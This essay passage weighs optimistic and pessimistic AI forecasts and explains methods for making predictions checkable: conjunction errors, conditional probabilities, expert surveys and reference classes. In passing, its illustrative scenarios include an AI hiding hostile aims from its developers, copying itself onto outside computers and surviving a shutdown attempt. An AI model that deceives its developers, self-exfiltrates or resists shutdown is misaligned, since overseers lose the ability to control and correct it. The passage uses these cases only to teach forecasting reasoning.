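On income, Andreessen expects people to have jobs however good machines become. He relies on comparative advantage, the economist David Ricardo's principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by trading with others. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or do 10 repairs in an hour, while a person can write one report or do one repair. The machine is better at both tasks, but in the time it takes to do one repair it could write ten reports, whereas the person could write only one. Total output is therefore higher if the person does repairs and the machine writes reports.

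This argument doesn't guarantee a wage anyone can live on. If an hour of the machine's time costs $1, a repair by the machine costs 10 cents, and no customer will pay a person more than that for the same repair. Andreessen adds that human wants are infinite, so demand for work is too. A critic published by the Genetic Literacy Project calls the manifesto a religious catechism and asks what evidence supports this claim. Even if the claim is true, machines could satisfy the new wants as well as the old ones.

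Amodei accepts the argument from comparative advantage for the short run. If AI does 90% of a job, he expects people to become more productive at the remaining 10%, which will grow until it employs almost everyone. In the long run, he thinks AI will become so capable and cheap that comparative advantage will no longer keep people employed, and society will have to reorganise its economy. He suggests a basic income, or an economy of AI systems that would decide what to reward people for and give them resources accordingly, using judgement ultimately derived from human values. He admits all such ideas have many problems.

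Either idea could give people an income without giving them anything useful to do, which Andreessen condemns. If Amodei is right about the long run, people will live on payments in a world of very cheap goods, and AI will have made their lives worse by Andreessen's own standard of usefulness and pride. Andreessen's optimism about AI therefore depends heavily on his claim about employment.

Amodei is less worried about meaning than about income. He likes swimming, video games and cycling up mountains, and doesn't mind that other people are much better at them. He thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships, and that people could still spend years on a very difficult project even if an AI could do it better. His argument is convincing about being outperformed but less so about being unneeded, because a doctor whose patients no longer need her loses the reason she became a doctor. In notes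 on the essay, Lockwood hopes Amodei will leave human biologists a role other than servants to the AI, and thinks he "sort-of does".

Bostrom takes the problem much further. His book, as the writer Calum Chace explains it, distinguishes shallow redundancy from deep redundancy. In shallow redundancy, machines do the jobs, but people can still find meaning in creativity, fun and unpaid work they enjoy. In deep redundancy, even pastimes lose their point, because tiny robots could keep people fit while they slept and an AI could put a new skill directly into someone's brain. Parenthood might also become redundant, because robots could be better parents and raising children would take up only a small part of a very long life.

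*Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* (2024) calls such a society "post-instrumental" and distinguishes it from one that has merely abolished work and scarcity. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* similarly contrasts it with earlier utopias, in which people still had problems but handled them better. Amodei describes a world of the older kind. He expects it to be imperfect and looks only 5 to 10 years past the arrival of powerful AI, so his remarks about swimming and friendship may be enough for that period, but they don't answer Bostrom's question about what comes afterwards.

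People in Bostrom's world could also alter their own minds so that being useless no longer made them despair. Hedonists would see this as a solution. Anyone who thinks achievement or being of use to others is good in itself would say that these people had still lost something good, even though the loss no longer distressed them.

Altman comes closest to explaining how people would still be needed. He thinks people are hard-wired to care about what other people think and do, and don't care much about machines. In an earlier essay quoted by BGR, he expected people to find new ways to be useful to each other. Some work has value because a person does it. People watch human chess players although computers play better, and a friend grieving a parent may want company from someone who has also lost one. Demand for such work could continue even if machines were better at every task.

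But Altman usually argues from feelings. Futurism quotes him saying that a farmer does "real work", that a farmer of the past might see modern jobs as a game to fill time, and that our jobs may look much more real than those of the future. In an interview reported by Fortune (2025), he predicted that people would find a way to "feel like the main characters" even when AI does everything humans used to do. He added that they would still be the main characters "in an important sense", but he needed to explain that sense, because someone can feel like the main character while other people, or machines, make all the decisions.

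Like Altman with his farmer, Amodei imagines how people from the past would see us. He suggests that hunter-gatherers might have thought life without hunting meaningless, and would have seen our well-fed society as devoid of purpose. Both men use the comparison to show that outsiders are poor judges of unfamiliar lives. That is reasonable, but it also weakens Altman's own certainty about how people will feel in a thousand years. The hunter-gatherers may also be right. People in richer countries tend to report less meaning, and although this doesn't show that growth reduces meaning, it is hardly evidence that people will find meaning without deliberate effort.

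### Where the theories agree

The optimists can reply that much of their case needs no single measure. For example, philosophers with different theories of flourishing agree that a cure that saves a child from malaria is good, though they disagree about why. Hedonists value the pleasure of her extra years and the pain she avoids, while desire theorists point out that she and her parents want her to live. Objective list theorists add the friendships and knowledge she will have time for, and Sen and Nussbaum would add what she becomes able to do.

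The same holds for most early deaths, most serious illness and severe poverty, and ending these is a large part of what Amodei promises. He expects AI to make it possible to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, to cut cancer deaths and cases by 95% or more, to prevent Alzheimer's disease and to cure most mental illness. He also hopes for another leap in crop yields, and for about half of the health benefits to reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years.

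If a future is at least as good as the present on every measure of flourishing and better on some, it is an improvement however the measures are weighted, as long as those that improve get some weight. Suppose life today scores 7 for health, 6 for income and 7 for control over one's life, and a future scores 9, 8 and 7 (all invented numbers). The future scores higher overall under any weighting that counts health or income. For the same reason, a reader can welcome a cure for cancer without first settling what flourishing is, which philosophers have disputed for centuries.

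When one score falls and others rise, whether the future is better depends on how much each score counts. If control drops from 7 to 3 while health and income each gain 2 points, the future is worse if control counts for more than a third of the total. An author who expects AI to make people richer and healthier but reduce their agency, purpose or political power therefore has to defend a view about how much those things matter.

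Amodei is most confident about the benefits on which theories of flourishing agree. He is more confident that AI can invent medical technologies than that it can reduce inequality, and he sees no strong reason to think it will advance democracy and peace in the way he expects it to advance health. If he is right, AI is more likely to improve health than to increase political freedom, and a loss of political freedom is a real possibility.

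He also overstates how far the agreement extends. Towards the end of the essay he suggests that many different attempts to imagine a good world lead roughly to his. He writes that it is easy to argue that children shouldn't die of preventable diseases, and easy from there to argue that everyone's children deserve the same protection. He thinks simple intuitions about fairness, cooperation and autonomy lead in this way to the rule of law and democracy.

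Agreement weakens at each stage. Almost every parent wants their child to survive, but far fewer people agree that everyone should be able to redesign their own body, and many reject liberal democracy. Amodei admits that not everyone will share his values. In Iain M. Banks's novel *The Player of Games*, a man from a free and generous society beats an emperor at the game that decides who rules the empire, and Amodei takes this to show that such values are a winning strategy. But Banks chose that outcome, so it isn't evidence for the claim. Even in real life, a strategy can win without being good for the people who live under it.

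### How the pessimists measure disaster

Yudkowsky and Soares predict that superintelligence would kill everyone, and they don't need a particular theory of flourishing to call this bad. Extinction would end people's pleasures, prevent them from getting nearly everything they want, and take away their friendships, knowledge and capabilities. Someone who believes that most lives contain more suffering than happiness might not regret the absence of future people, and someone who counts only the living might not mind if humanity died out peacefully because people stopped having children. But neither view makes it good to kill eight billion people who want to live.

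Disempowerment is different because Kulveit and colleagues value control in two ways. They first treat it as a means, because people who lose their influence may lose income, health and freedom too. But they also count relative disempowerment as an enormous loss even if nobody lives worse than today, which treats control as an end. Applying the test to the optimists shows the same kind of change. Treating control as an end requires the premise that control over one's future matters in itself.

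Many people would accept that premise, as anyone who follows Nussbaum's list must. Hedonists can't, but they may still have reason to worry. Suppose people who keep control reliably score 8 for happiness, while people who give it up score 9 unless conditions later collapse, which they could no longer prevent, and their score drops to 2. If the chance of collapse is 20%, giving up control yields an average of 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 2 = 7.6, so even a hedonist should keep it. If the chance is 10%, the average is 8.3 and the hedonist should give it up. With these invented figures, the two choices are equally good when the risk is one in seven. A pessimist who argues this way has to estimate the risk of collapse, because a general warning about powerlessness doesn't show whether that risk is high enough to justify keeping control.

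Pessimists can also miscount losses. Those who count the people AI might kill should also count any people who would die during a delay from diseases AI would otherwise have cured. Andreessen is right to demand this, though he leaves out the people AI might kill. It would also help if pessimists gave separate probabilities for extinction and disempowerment, since people who agree about how bad extinction would be may disagree completely about disempowerment.

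### Which arguments survive

Amodei's case for better health and less poverty holds on nearly any theory of flourishing. His later essay emphasises that the case is conditional, calling *Machines of Loving Grace* the "dream" of a civilisation that had already dealt with the risks. His hopes for democracy also assume that people will keep political power after the economy stops needing their work. He says that people will have to fight for a good outcome, but doesn't explain what leverage they would have. He also says that meaning comes mostly from relationships, and assumes without saying so that being needed by others adds little to them.

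Altman's claim that faster science will improve lives still holds for medicine and anything else that relieves hardship. His defence of future jobs depends on the premise that feeling important is as good as being important. He could instead predict that people will endorse those jobs on reflection, which would fit his complaint about social media. But his example of the farmer is no evidence for that prediction.

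Andreessen's manifesto makes a sound argument that cheap goods help people who lack them. His broader claim that AI will make people flourish depends on two more premises. The first is that people will have paid work that gives them enough to live on and a reason for pride. He states that there will always be paid work for people, but his argument doesn't show that it will provide either. The second is that more choice as a consumer outweighs less control over decisions that machines make, and he never says why it should.

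Bostrom promises less than the others, and Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2024) describes him as relatively cautious about endorsing particular features of a utopia. His question still stands because asking it requires no theory of well-being. Once machines supply every means, only the ends are left, and anyone who still thinks something is missing has identified an end that health and wealth did not provide. To call the result a utopia, he would also have to assume that a person's life can go very well when nobody needs anything that person does.

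## Turning scenarios into forecasts that can be checked

An author can use one measure of flourishing consistently and still be wrong about what will happen. Such mistakes are hard to detect in a scenario, because if events go differently, the author can say it described only one possible future. Testing a scenario requires picking specific events from it and giving each a probability and a date.

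### Why a detailed story misleads

In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would break off. The second group gave higher probabilities on average. But the combination can't be more likely, because relations break off in every case where both things happen, and could also break off without an invasion. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a combination of events more probable than one of those events alone. The invasion made the break easier to imagine by giving the forecasters a reason for it.

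Stories about AI can mislead in the same way. Suppose a writer predicts that AI will automate most AI research by 2030 (50%), that the United States and China will then race without any agreement (60%), that an AI will hide hostile aims from its developers during the race (40%), and that it will go on to seize control of the world (30%). These figures are invented, and each assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The whole story has a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 3.6%. If the writer adds that the AI uses an engineered virus (50%), the probability falls to 1.8%, though many readers will find the story more convincing because they can now picture the ending. Each added detail also lowers the probability of a hopeful story about cheap cures and very long lives. A scenario as detailed as AI 2027 is unlikely to come true in full, so it makes more sense to grade its dated events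 one at a time.

Forecasts about whole scenarios are also easy to misreport. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presents a panel of experts who regularly answer questions about AI, describes one case. The institute asked panelists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the state of AI most closely matched a "rapid" progress scenario. The average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected it after a critic objected. The two differ because a panelist could think the full scenario nearly impossible and still expect 23% of colleagues to choose it as the closest match.

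Multiplying probabilities can also make almost anything look unlikely. A critic might divide the path to an AI catastrophe into six steps and give each one 60%, which feels generous. The product is under 5%, but it would be about 38% if the right figure for each step were 85%. People often underrate the later steps because they forget to assume that the earlier ones have already happened. An AI that has already deceived its developers and copied itself onto other computers is much more likely to survive an attempted shutdown than a typical AI is today.

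The critic may also have missed other routes to the same outcome. If the story above has a 3.6% chance, a gradual loss of human control 4% and a terrorist attack using AI 2%, and these are independent, the chance that at least one happens is about 9.3%. Refuting the story leaves the other two routes open. Likewise, someone who shows that nobody will live to 150 hasn't refuted the broader claim that AI will improve health. It helps to estimate the probability of the broad event directly as well as by multiplication. If the two answers are far apart, the forecaster has probably underrated a step, overlooked a route or been persuaded by a good story.

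### Writing a forecast that can come due

Amodei claims in *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. Looser versions of this claim are common. Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, lists the main conclusions of an international panel that reports on AI every five years, including that AI is "compressing research timescales", with no figure for how much. In November, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) described a survey of 250 people, nearly all of whom expected AI to bring an important discovery in their field sooner. They had to imagine a discovery that would take ten years without AI, so their answers measure expectations, not actual acceleration.

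Amodei's claim also compares the real world with one that has no AI, which nobody can observe. To make the claim checkable, a forecaster must replace that comparison with something countable. The forecaster first picks one of the many claims that "biological progress" covers, such as faster drug development or fewer deaths from cancer. The next steps are to name a measure and its present level, set a date, write resolution criteria covering who decides and from which data, and state any conditions the forecast depends on.

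The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* includes a well-worded question. The survey asked when an AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, with 80% success, on a test run by the research organisation METR. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the level was 1.5 hours. The median expert gave a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030. The median superforecaster, a generalist with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037. METR added a newer model to its results on 8 May, while the survey was still running, which is a good reason to date the starting level too.

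Amodei's claim might become any of these three forecasts. The thresholds are only illustrations.

| Version | Measure and recent level | Event | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | New drugs approved by the US drug regulator, about 50 a year from 2020 to 2024 | At least 150 in one calendar year by the end of 2035 | The regulator's annual list |
| Cancer | US cancer death rate, adjusted for age, which fell by about a third from 1991 to 2022 | The rate for 2040 is at most half the rate for 2025 | Official death statistics, as first published |
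| Cancer, if powerful AI arrives | The same death rate | The same fall, provided that powerful AI exists by the end of 2030 | The same statistics, and a vote by five named biologists on whether powerful AI exists |

The cancer versions come closest to Amodei's idea of compression. If the death rate keeps falling by the same percentage each year as it did from 1991 to 2022, it will take a little over 50 years to halve, so halving it in 15 years would fit about 50 years of progress into 15. Amodei also predicts that AI could cut cancer deaths by 95% or more. At the old pace that would take more than 200 years, so by this measure his prediction requires at least twice as much progress as a compressed century.

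No version captures the whole claim. A regulator could approve more drugs by lowering its standards, and cancer deaths could fall because fewer people smoke. Writing several versions helps, as long as the forecaster says beforehand which one matters most. The conditional version includes a test for whether powerful AI has arrived. Amodei's 5 to 10 years begin only then, so without a test the forecast has no deadline. If the biologists vote that powerful AI hasn't arrived by 2030, the conditional forecast is void, neither right nor wrong.

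Small differences in wording can change forecasts by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that AI Impacts ran in October 2023. Some were asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave it a 50% chance by 2047. Others were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast gave that a 50% chance by 2116. In the next survey, from December 2024, the gap was still 56 years, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

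Asking experts to forecast a clearly defined event shows where they disagree, without resolving the disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey on whether AI would, by 2040, solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts gave this an 81% chance, while another quarter gave it 30%. The criteria must still state whether a company's announcement is enough or mathematicians have to accept the proof first.

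### What conditional optimism hides

Many optimists say that AI will turn out well if people manage the risks. That is a claim about P(good | managed), the probability of a good outcome given that people manage the risks. A reader who wants to know what to expect needs P(good), which also depends on how likely good management is and what happens without it:

P(good) = P(good | managed) × P(managed) + P(good | not managed) × P(not managed)

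The overall chance of a good outcome depends on how likely good management is, so an optimist who gives only the chance under good management hasn't given a complete forecast. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 90% with good management and 20% without it. If good management is as likely as not, the overall chance, P(good), is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 55%. If good management has an 80% chance, P(good) rises to 76%, and if it has a 30% chance, P(good) falls to 41%.

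The word "managed" also needs a definition that doesn't depend on how things turn out. If any disaster counts as a failure to manage the risks, then P(good | managed) is close to 100% by definition and provides no information about AI. A better condition would be something people can observe before the outcome is known, such as whether the United States and China both require outside safety tests for new AI models by the end of 2028.

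*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an unconditional forecast that Amodei gave on a podcast, a 10% to 25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation. This covers both failures of the AI itself and misuse by people, companies and states. To take invented figures, if the chance of catastrophe were 2% with good management and 40% without it, his range would imply a 39% to 79% chance of good management. His range is therefore compatible with thinking that people will probably fail to manage the risks, which most readers would not conclude from a hopeful essay.

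Pessimists make conditional claims too. Yudkowsky and Soares claim in their title that everyone dies *if* someone builds superintelligence. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain Their Case* (2026) adds the condition that labs build it with present methods, and reports that Yudkowsky rejects percentages. A reader who is 95% confident in the claim, but sees only a 40% chance that anyone builds such a system by 2040, should put the risk from a system built by then at 38%.

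*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers conditional forecasts. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI over the following five years. If things went on as usual, they thought 18 of the risks had a more than 10% chance of leading to catastrophe. With practical safeguards, the number fell to five. The difference shows how much the experts expect safeguards to help, but readers still need to know how likely governments and companies are to adopt them.

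The study's examples of catastrophe are more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A single severe hurricane can cause losses that large, so the study's probability estimates aren't comparable with estimates of existential catastrophe. If the 18 risks were independent, those estimates would imply a more than 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. The risks overlap, so the implied chance is lower, but experts who rate risks one at a time should check whether they believe the total. A wider definition of harm has also narrowed at least one dispute between worried and sceptical forecasters.

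### One scale from extremely good to extremely bad

A person who warns of extinction and a person who expects enormous benefits can check whether they disagree by each dividing a total probability of 100% among the same set of outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Each then has to give a probability for every outcome, including those in the middle.

AI Impacts used such a scale in 2023. Grace and colleagues asked researchers to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point and divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports 2,704 responses.

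| Long-run impact | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, for example if people soon flourish far more | 23% | 10% |
| More good than bad | 29% | 25% |
| Roughly neutral | 21% | 20% |
| More bad than good | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, for example if humanity dies out | 9% | 5% |

The means add up to 100%, but the medians add up to only 75%, because the person in the middle of the group differs from row to row.

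Of the respondents, 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Although 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, 48% of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among those who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59% gave extremely good ones at least a 5% chance. Most news coverage left this out. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines were all variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, but the median probability for extremely good outcomes was twice as high.

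*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an earlier survey, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, that used the same five-step scale. Respondents from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI gave good outcomes an average probability of 41%, while a group of the most cited AI researchers gave them 60%. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that 11% of respondents to a 2019 survey put all their probability on good outcomes, and suggests that this might be overconfidence. Among AI Impacts' respondents, the median probability of extremely good outcomes fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and stayed there in 2023, while the median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in all three years.

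Surveys that make each person choose one answer don't show this mixture of hope and fear. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 survey in which the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI's long-run impact. Of these, 48.5% expected it to be fairly or very good, and 9.7% expected it to be extremely negative. If everyone in such a survey gave good outcomes a 70% chance and catastrophe 20%, they might all choose "good", and the results would show no fear of catastrophe.

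AI Impacts published its latest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. Portfolio reports that the median chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Only about 10% of the people invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. The 18.3% mean and the 9% mean in the table don't show that researchers' fears doubled, because the questions were worded differently and the newer figure comes from a direct question about disaster alone, which doesn't make people weigh it against good outcomes.

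The scale lets readers compare people's views but not check them, because "in the long run" has no date and AI Impacts left respondents to decide what flourishing is. Two people who both put 20% on an extremely good outcome may have different outcomes in mind. The answers also assume that the machines will exist, so they too are conditional.

### Signs that nobody can check a forecast

The easiest way to spot a forecast that can't be checked is to look for a missing date. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training method behind ChatGPT, warned in September 2026 of "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI "in the very near term". The warning may be sensible, but no future event would show whether he judged the risk correctly. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that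 led to modern AI, was more specific. He told the BBC that 10% was "not an unreasonable estimate" of the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next ten years, but added that nobody knows how to estimate it (International Business Times).

Even Hinton's forecast is hard to score. Nobody would be left to score it if the event happened, and survival is the likely outcome under both a 10% forecast and a 1% one. Pessimists therefore need to forecast earlier events that their view makes more likely, such as an AI copying itself to outside computers against its developers' instructions. These forecasts need a probability as well as a date. Amodei's worry that AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months has a date, but "could" fits a 1% chance as well as a 60% one.

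Another warning sign is a definition that can change after people have made their forecasts. On Manifold (2024), a website where people bet play money on future events, users bet on whether the median probability given to extremely bad outcomes would exceed 5% in the "next" AI Impacts survey. Traders disagreed about whether the 2023 survey counted, and the question's creator decided to wait for the 2024 results and extend the deadline. For another market, *What will be the average P(doom) of AI researchers in 2025?*, the creator planned to exclude surveys with major flaws, which would be judged by discussion or a vote in the comments. People who had bet on the answer could therefore help decide which surveys counted.

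Readers may not notice when an author would count any outcome as support. A pessimist might say that an AI accident proves the danger is real, and that a year without one proves only that AI is hiding its aims. An optimist might credit AI if drug approvals rise and blame regulators if they don't. Both are inconsistent, because a person's present estimate should equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely that result is. Suppose Ella gives catastrophe a 20% chance and thinks a serious accident in the next two years has a 40% chance. If an accident would raise her estimate to 29%, two years without one must lower it to 14%, since 0.4 × 29% + 0.6 × 14% = 20%. Readers can ask any forecaster which result would lower their estimate, and to what figure.

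## Choosing the past cases to compare AI with

A forecast with a date and clear resolution criteria still needs a probability. One way to estimate it is from the base rate among similar past cases. This works well for building projects because there have been many similar ones. But people disagree about which past cases resemble AI, and the probability depends heavily on the cases they choose.

### How the method works for building projects

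The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was once on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members guessed that they needed another 18 to 30 months. One of them asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. He recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. The team carried on and took eight years, and schools rarely used the result.

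*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) uses this story to explain reference class forecasting. A planner first finds a class of similar past projects, large enough for statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison. She then works out how their results varied and places her own project in that range. She doesn't try to predict which problem will delay it. The method protects her from the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how much time and money one's own plans will take.

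For roads, Flyvbjerg used 172 completed projects. About half went over budget by more than 15%, and about a fifth by more than 32%. A planner who thinks a motorway will cost £100 million should therefore budget £115 million if she accepts an even chance of overspending, or £132 million if she wants an 80% chance of staying within budget. She may add less only if she has evidence that she estimates costs better than the earlier planners did. The British government has required such adjustments for large transport projects since 2004.

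*The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) examined 2,062 public projects in 104 countries. Average costs exceeded the estimates for all eight types of project, by 24% for roads and 85% for dams, and planners had not become more accurate over time. The paper also cites several independent evaluations that support reference class forecasting. Planners often resist this method because they think their project is unlike any other. *Uniqueness Bias* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2024) studied 219 projects and found that those whose managers saw them as unique tended to perform worse. Someone who rejects every comparison because AI is unprecedented may be making the same mistake.

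But the method has its best record where past cases are plentiful and the technology is familiar. Flyvbjerg writes that a suitable class of past cases is harder to find for new technologies, and that the method may fail to predict outcomes more extreme than anything in the past. AI is a new technology, and human extinction would be more extreme than anything in recorded history.

### One event, many base rates

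Suppose an insurer wants to know how likely a young woman with a sports car is to crash this year. The crash rate is 10% for drivers her age, 4% for women, 12% for sports car owners and 3% for people in her village (all figures invented). The insurer could look only at other young women in her village who drive sports cars, but there may not be any.

This is the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that even people who treat a probability as a personal degree of belief, rather than a frequency, face a version of it. A forecaster therefore can't avoid the problem by calling her number a judgement.

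An event with no precedent can still belong to several classes of events that have happened before. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) quotes an example from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. In 2015, people wondered whether Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever done so, but leaving could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. All of these had happened before, at different rates.

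### Five comparisons for AI

General-purpose technologies are those that many industries can use and build on, such as steam power, electricity and computers. The economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar listed 24 of them, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. Comparing AI with these technologies suggests that it will spread over decades and make people much richer, with painful losses for some workers, and that humanity will survive it. The comparison is a poor one if AI can speed up its own spread. Factory owners had to work out how to redesign their buildings around electric motors, but a sufficiently capable AI could do such redesigning itself. The comparison is also limited because no earlier technology could make its own plans.

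The farming and industrial revolutions suggest faster growth. The economist Robin Hanson estimates that the world economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 1,000 years once they farmed and every 15 years once they industrialized. Growth therefore sped up about 250-fold, then about 67-fold. A third jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. But these are only two cases, and they don't show that another jump will happen or that AI would cause it. They also give limited reason to expect faster growth to help people flourish. Early farmers were often shorter and less healthy than the hunters before them, and British workers' pay lagged behind output for decades during the industrial revolution.

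Sceptics often compare warnings about AI with failed predictions of doom, such as preachers' many announcements of the end of the world and the biologist Paul Ehrlich's 1968 prediction that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. These failures suggest that such warnings deserve little belief, but they are weak evidence about the danger itself. Villagers who have heard a hundred false alarms about their dam have learned something about the people who raise alarms but not much about the dam. Some warnings also look wrong because people acted on them. Chemists warned in the 1970s that certain gases were destroying the ozone layer, governments restricted the gases, and the worst did not happen.

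Pessimists prefer to compare AI with the arrival of a more capable species. About 60,000 years ago, our species shared the planet with at least four other kinds of human, including the Neanderthals, and all of them have since died out. Gorillas survive partly because people choose to protect them. But the base rate of extinction depends heavily on which cases are counted, since only about 80 of some 6,000 mammal species have died out since 1500. The causes of the earlier human extinctions are also uncertain, because the climate was changing and Neanderthals interbred with our ancestors. The comparison also fits badly because companies train AI, test it and can change it before release, and Neanderthals had no such control over their rivals. Optimists and pessimists disagree about whether that control is enough to keep people safe.

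People have so far survived nuclear weapons, and no country has used one in war for 81 years. Optimists can credit treaties and caution, while pessimists can point to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when luck seems to have played a part. Only nine countries have these weapons, which require rare materials and large factories, whereas AI is software that people can copy and that companies earn money by spreading. Nuclear weapons also have no aims of their own, so their history can help us assess the risk that people misuse AI, but hardly at all the risk that AI acts against people.

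### How the number of cases decides the answer

If a catastrophe has never happened in a class of past cases, its base rate is zero, but few people would conclude that it is impossible. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule in the 18th century that avoids this problem. If something has happened *k* times in *n* similar cases, the rule gives it a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) next time. With no catastrophes, that is 1/(*n* + 2).

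Ten past cases without a catastrophe therefore give 1/12, or about 8%. A hundred give 1/102, about 1%, and a thousand give 1/1,002, about 0.1%.

An optimist might count the last thousand important inventions and estimate a 0.1% chance that AI will kill everyone. A pessimist might object that most of those inventions, such as the zip and the dishwasher, could never have killed everyone, and count only the ten that gave people new power to kill millions. The pessimist's estimate is more than 80 times higher, although the two agree about everything that has happened.

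Laplace's rule assumes that each case had the same unknown chance of catastrophe. Adding 990 harmless inventions to the class should make AI look safer only if AI resembles them, and a forecaster can't use the rule to find out whether it does.

It also assumes that, before seeing any cases, the forecaster thinks every possible rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. With no cases, it therefore puts the chance of a catastrophe at 50%. When *n* is small, the result depends heavily on this starting point. A forecaster who starts from 1%, and holds that belief as firmly as if she had seen a hundred cases, reaches 1/110, or 0.9%, after ten more cases without a catastrophe, instead of 8%.

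A probability also needs to be stated with the period it covers. After *n* = 81 years without nuclear weapons being used in war, the rule gives a probability of 1/83, or 1.2%, that they will be used in the next year. The probability of at least one use in the next *m* years is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1), which is 47% for the 74 years to the end of 2100.

### Averaging over several classes

A forecaster who can't decide between classes can weight each one by how good a guide to AI she thinks it is, then average the results. Farah and George both want to estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They leave out the farming and industrial revolutions because they can learn almost nothing about extinction from two cases. The first three probabilities come from applying Laplace's rule to 24 general-purpose technologies, 200 warnings of doom and ten dangerous technologies. The counts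 of warnings and dangerous technologies are invented, as are the weights and the 30% probability for a more capable species.

| Class | Probability | Farah's weight | George's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | 3.8% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Failed predictions of doom | 0.5% | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Dangerous technologies | 8.3% | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| A more capable species | 30% | 0.05 | 0.50 |
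| Weighted average | | 4.8% | 17.5% |

Of George's 17.5%, 15 points come from the comparison with a more capable species, so his answer depends mainly on the least certain figure in the table. If he based that figure on mammals since 1500, Laplace's rule would give 1.3% and his average would fall to 3.1%. If he based it on the four extinct kinds of human, the rule would give 5/6, or 83%, and his average would rise to 44%. With the same changes, Farah's average would range only from 3.4% to 7.5%. Both should publish these ranges with their averages.

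Averaging across classes can also count the same history twice, because some cases, such as nuclear power and computers, belong to more than one class. A forecaster should write down the weights for the classes before calculating the average, as with the weights for measures of flourishing.

### What people mean by the outside view

Forecasters call an estimate based on comparable past cases an outside view, and one based on the details of the case at hand an inside view. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, complains that people also use “outside view” for many other things. They may mean that they have extended a trend, averaged several methods, adopted the opinion of most experts, or adjusted their forecast because they think their colleagues are biased. Some mean only that a claim sounds like science fiction. Kokotajlo's impression was that only about 20% of uses involved a reference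 class, meaning a set of comparable past cases.

The evidence for the outside view comes largely from reference classes like Flyvbjerg's roads. Someone who says that an AI takeover is unlikely "on the outside view" may have no past cases in mind, only a feeling that the idea is strange. The feeling may be right, but data on road budgets don't support it.

Kokotajlo asks people to drop the term and name the method they used. He distinguishes reference classes from analogies, which can rest on fewer cases and weaker similarities. His example is the choice between thinking of AI as a technology and thinking of it as a new intelligent species. By this standard, most of the five comparisons are analogies, and applying Laplace's rule to them doesn't make them any stronger.

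Reviewers replied beneath the post that a ban goes too far. One thinks asking people what they mean is enough. Another still finds it useful to distinguish reasoning based on broad patterns from reasoning based on mechanisms, but agrees that calling Hanson's sequence of growth revolutions an outside view overstates its strength.

### Whether any class supports a probability of extinction

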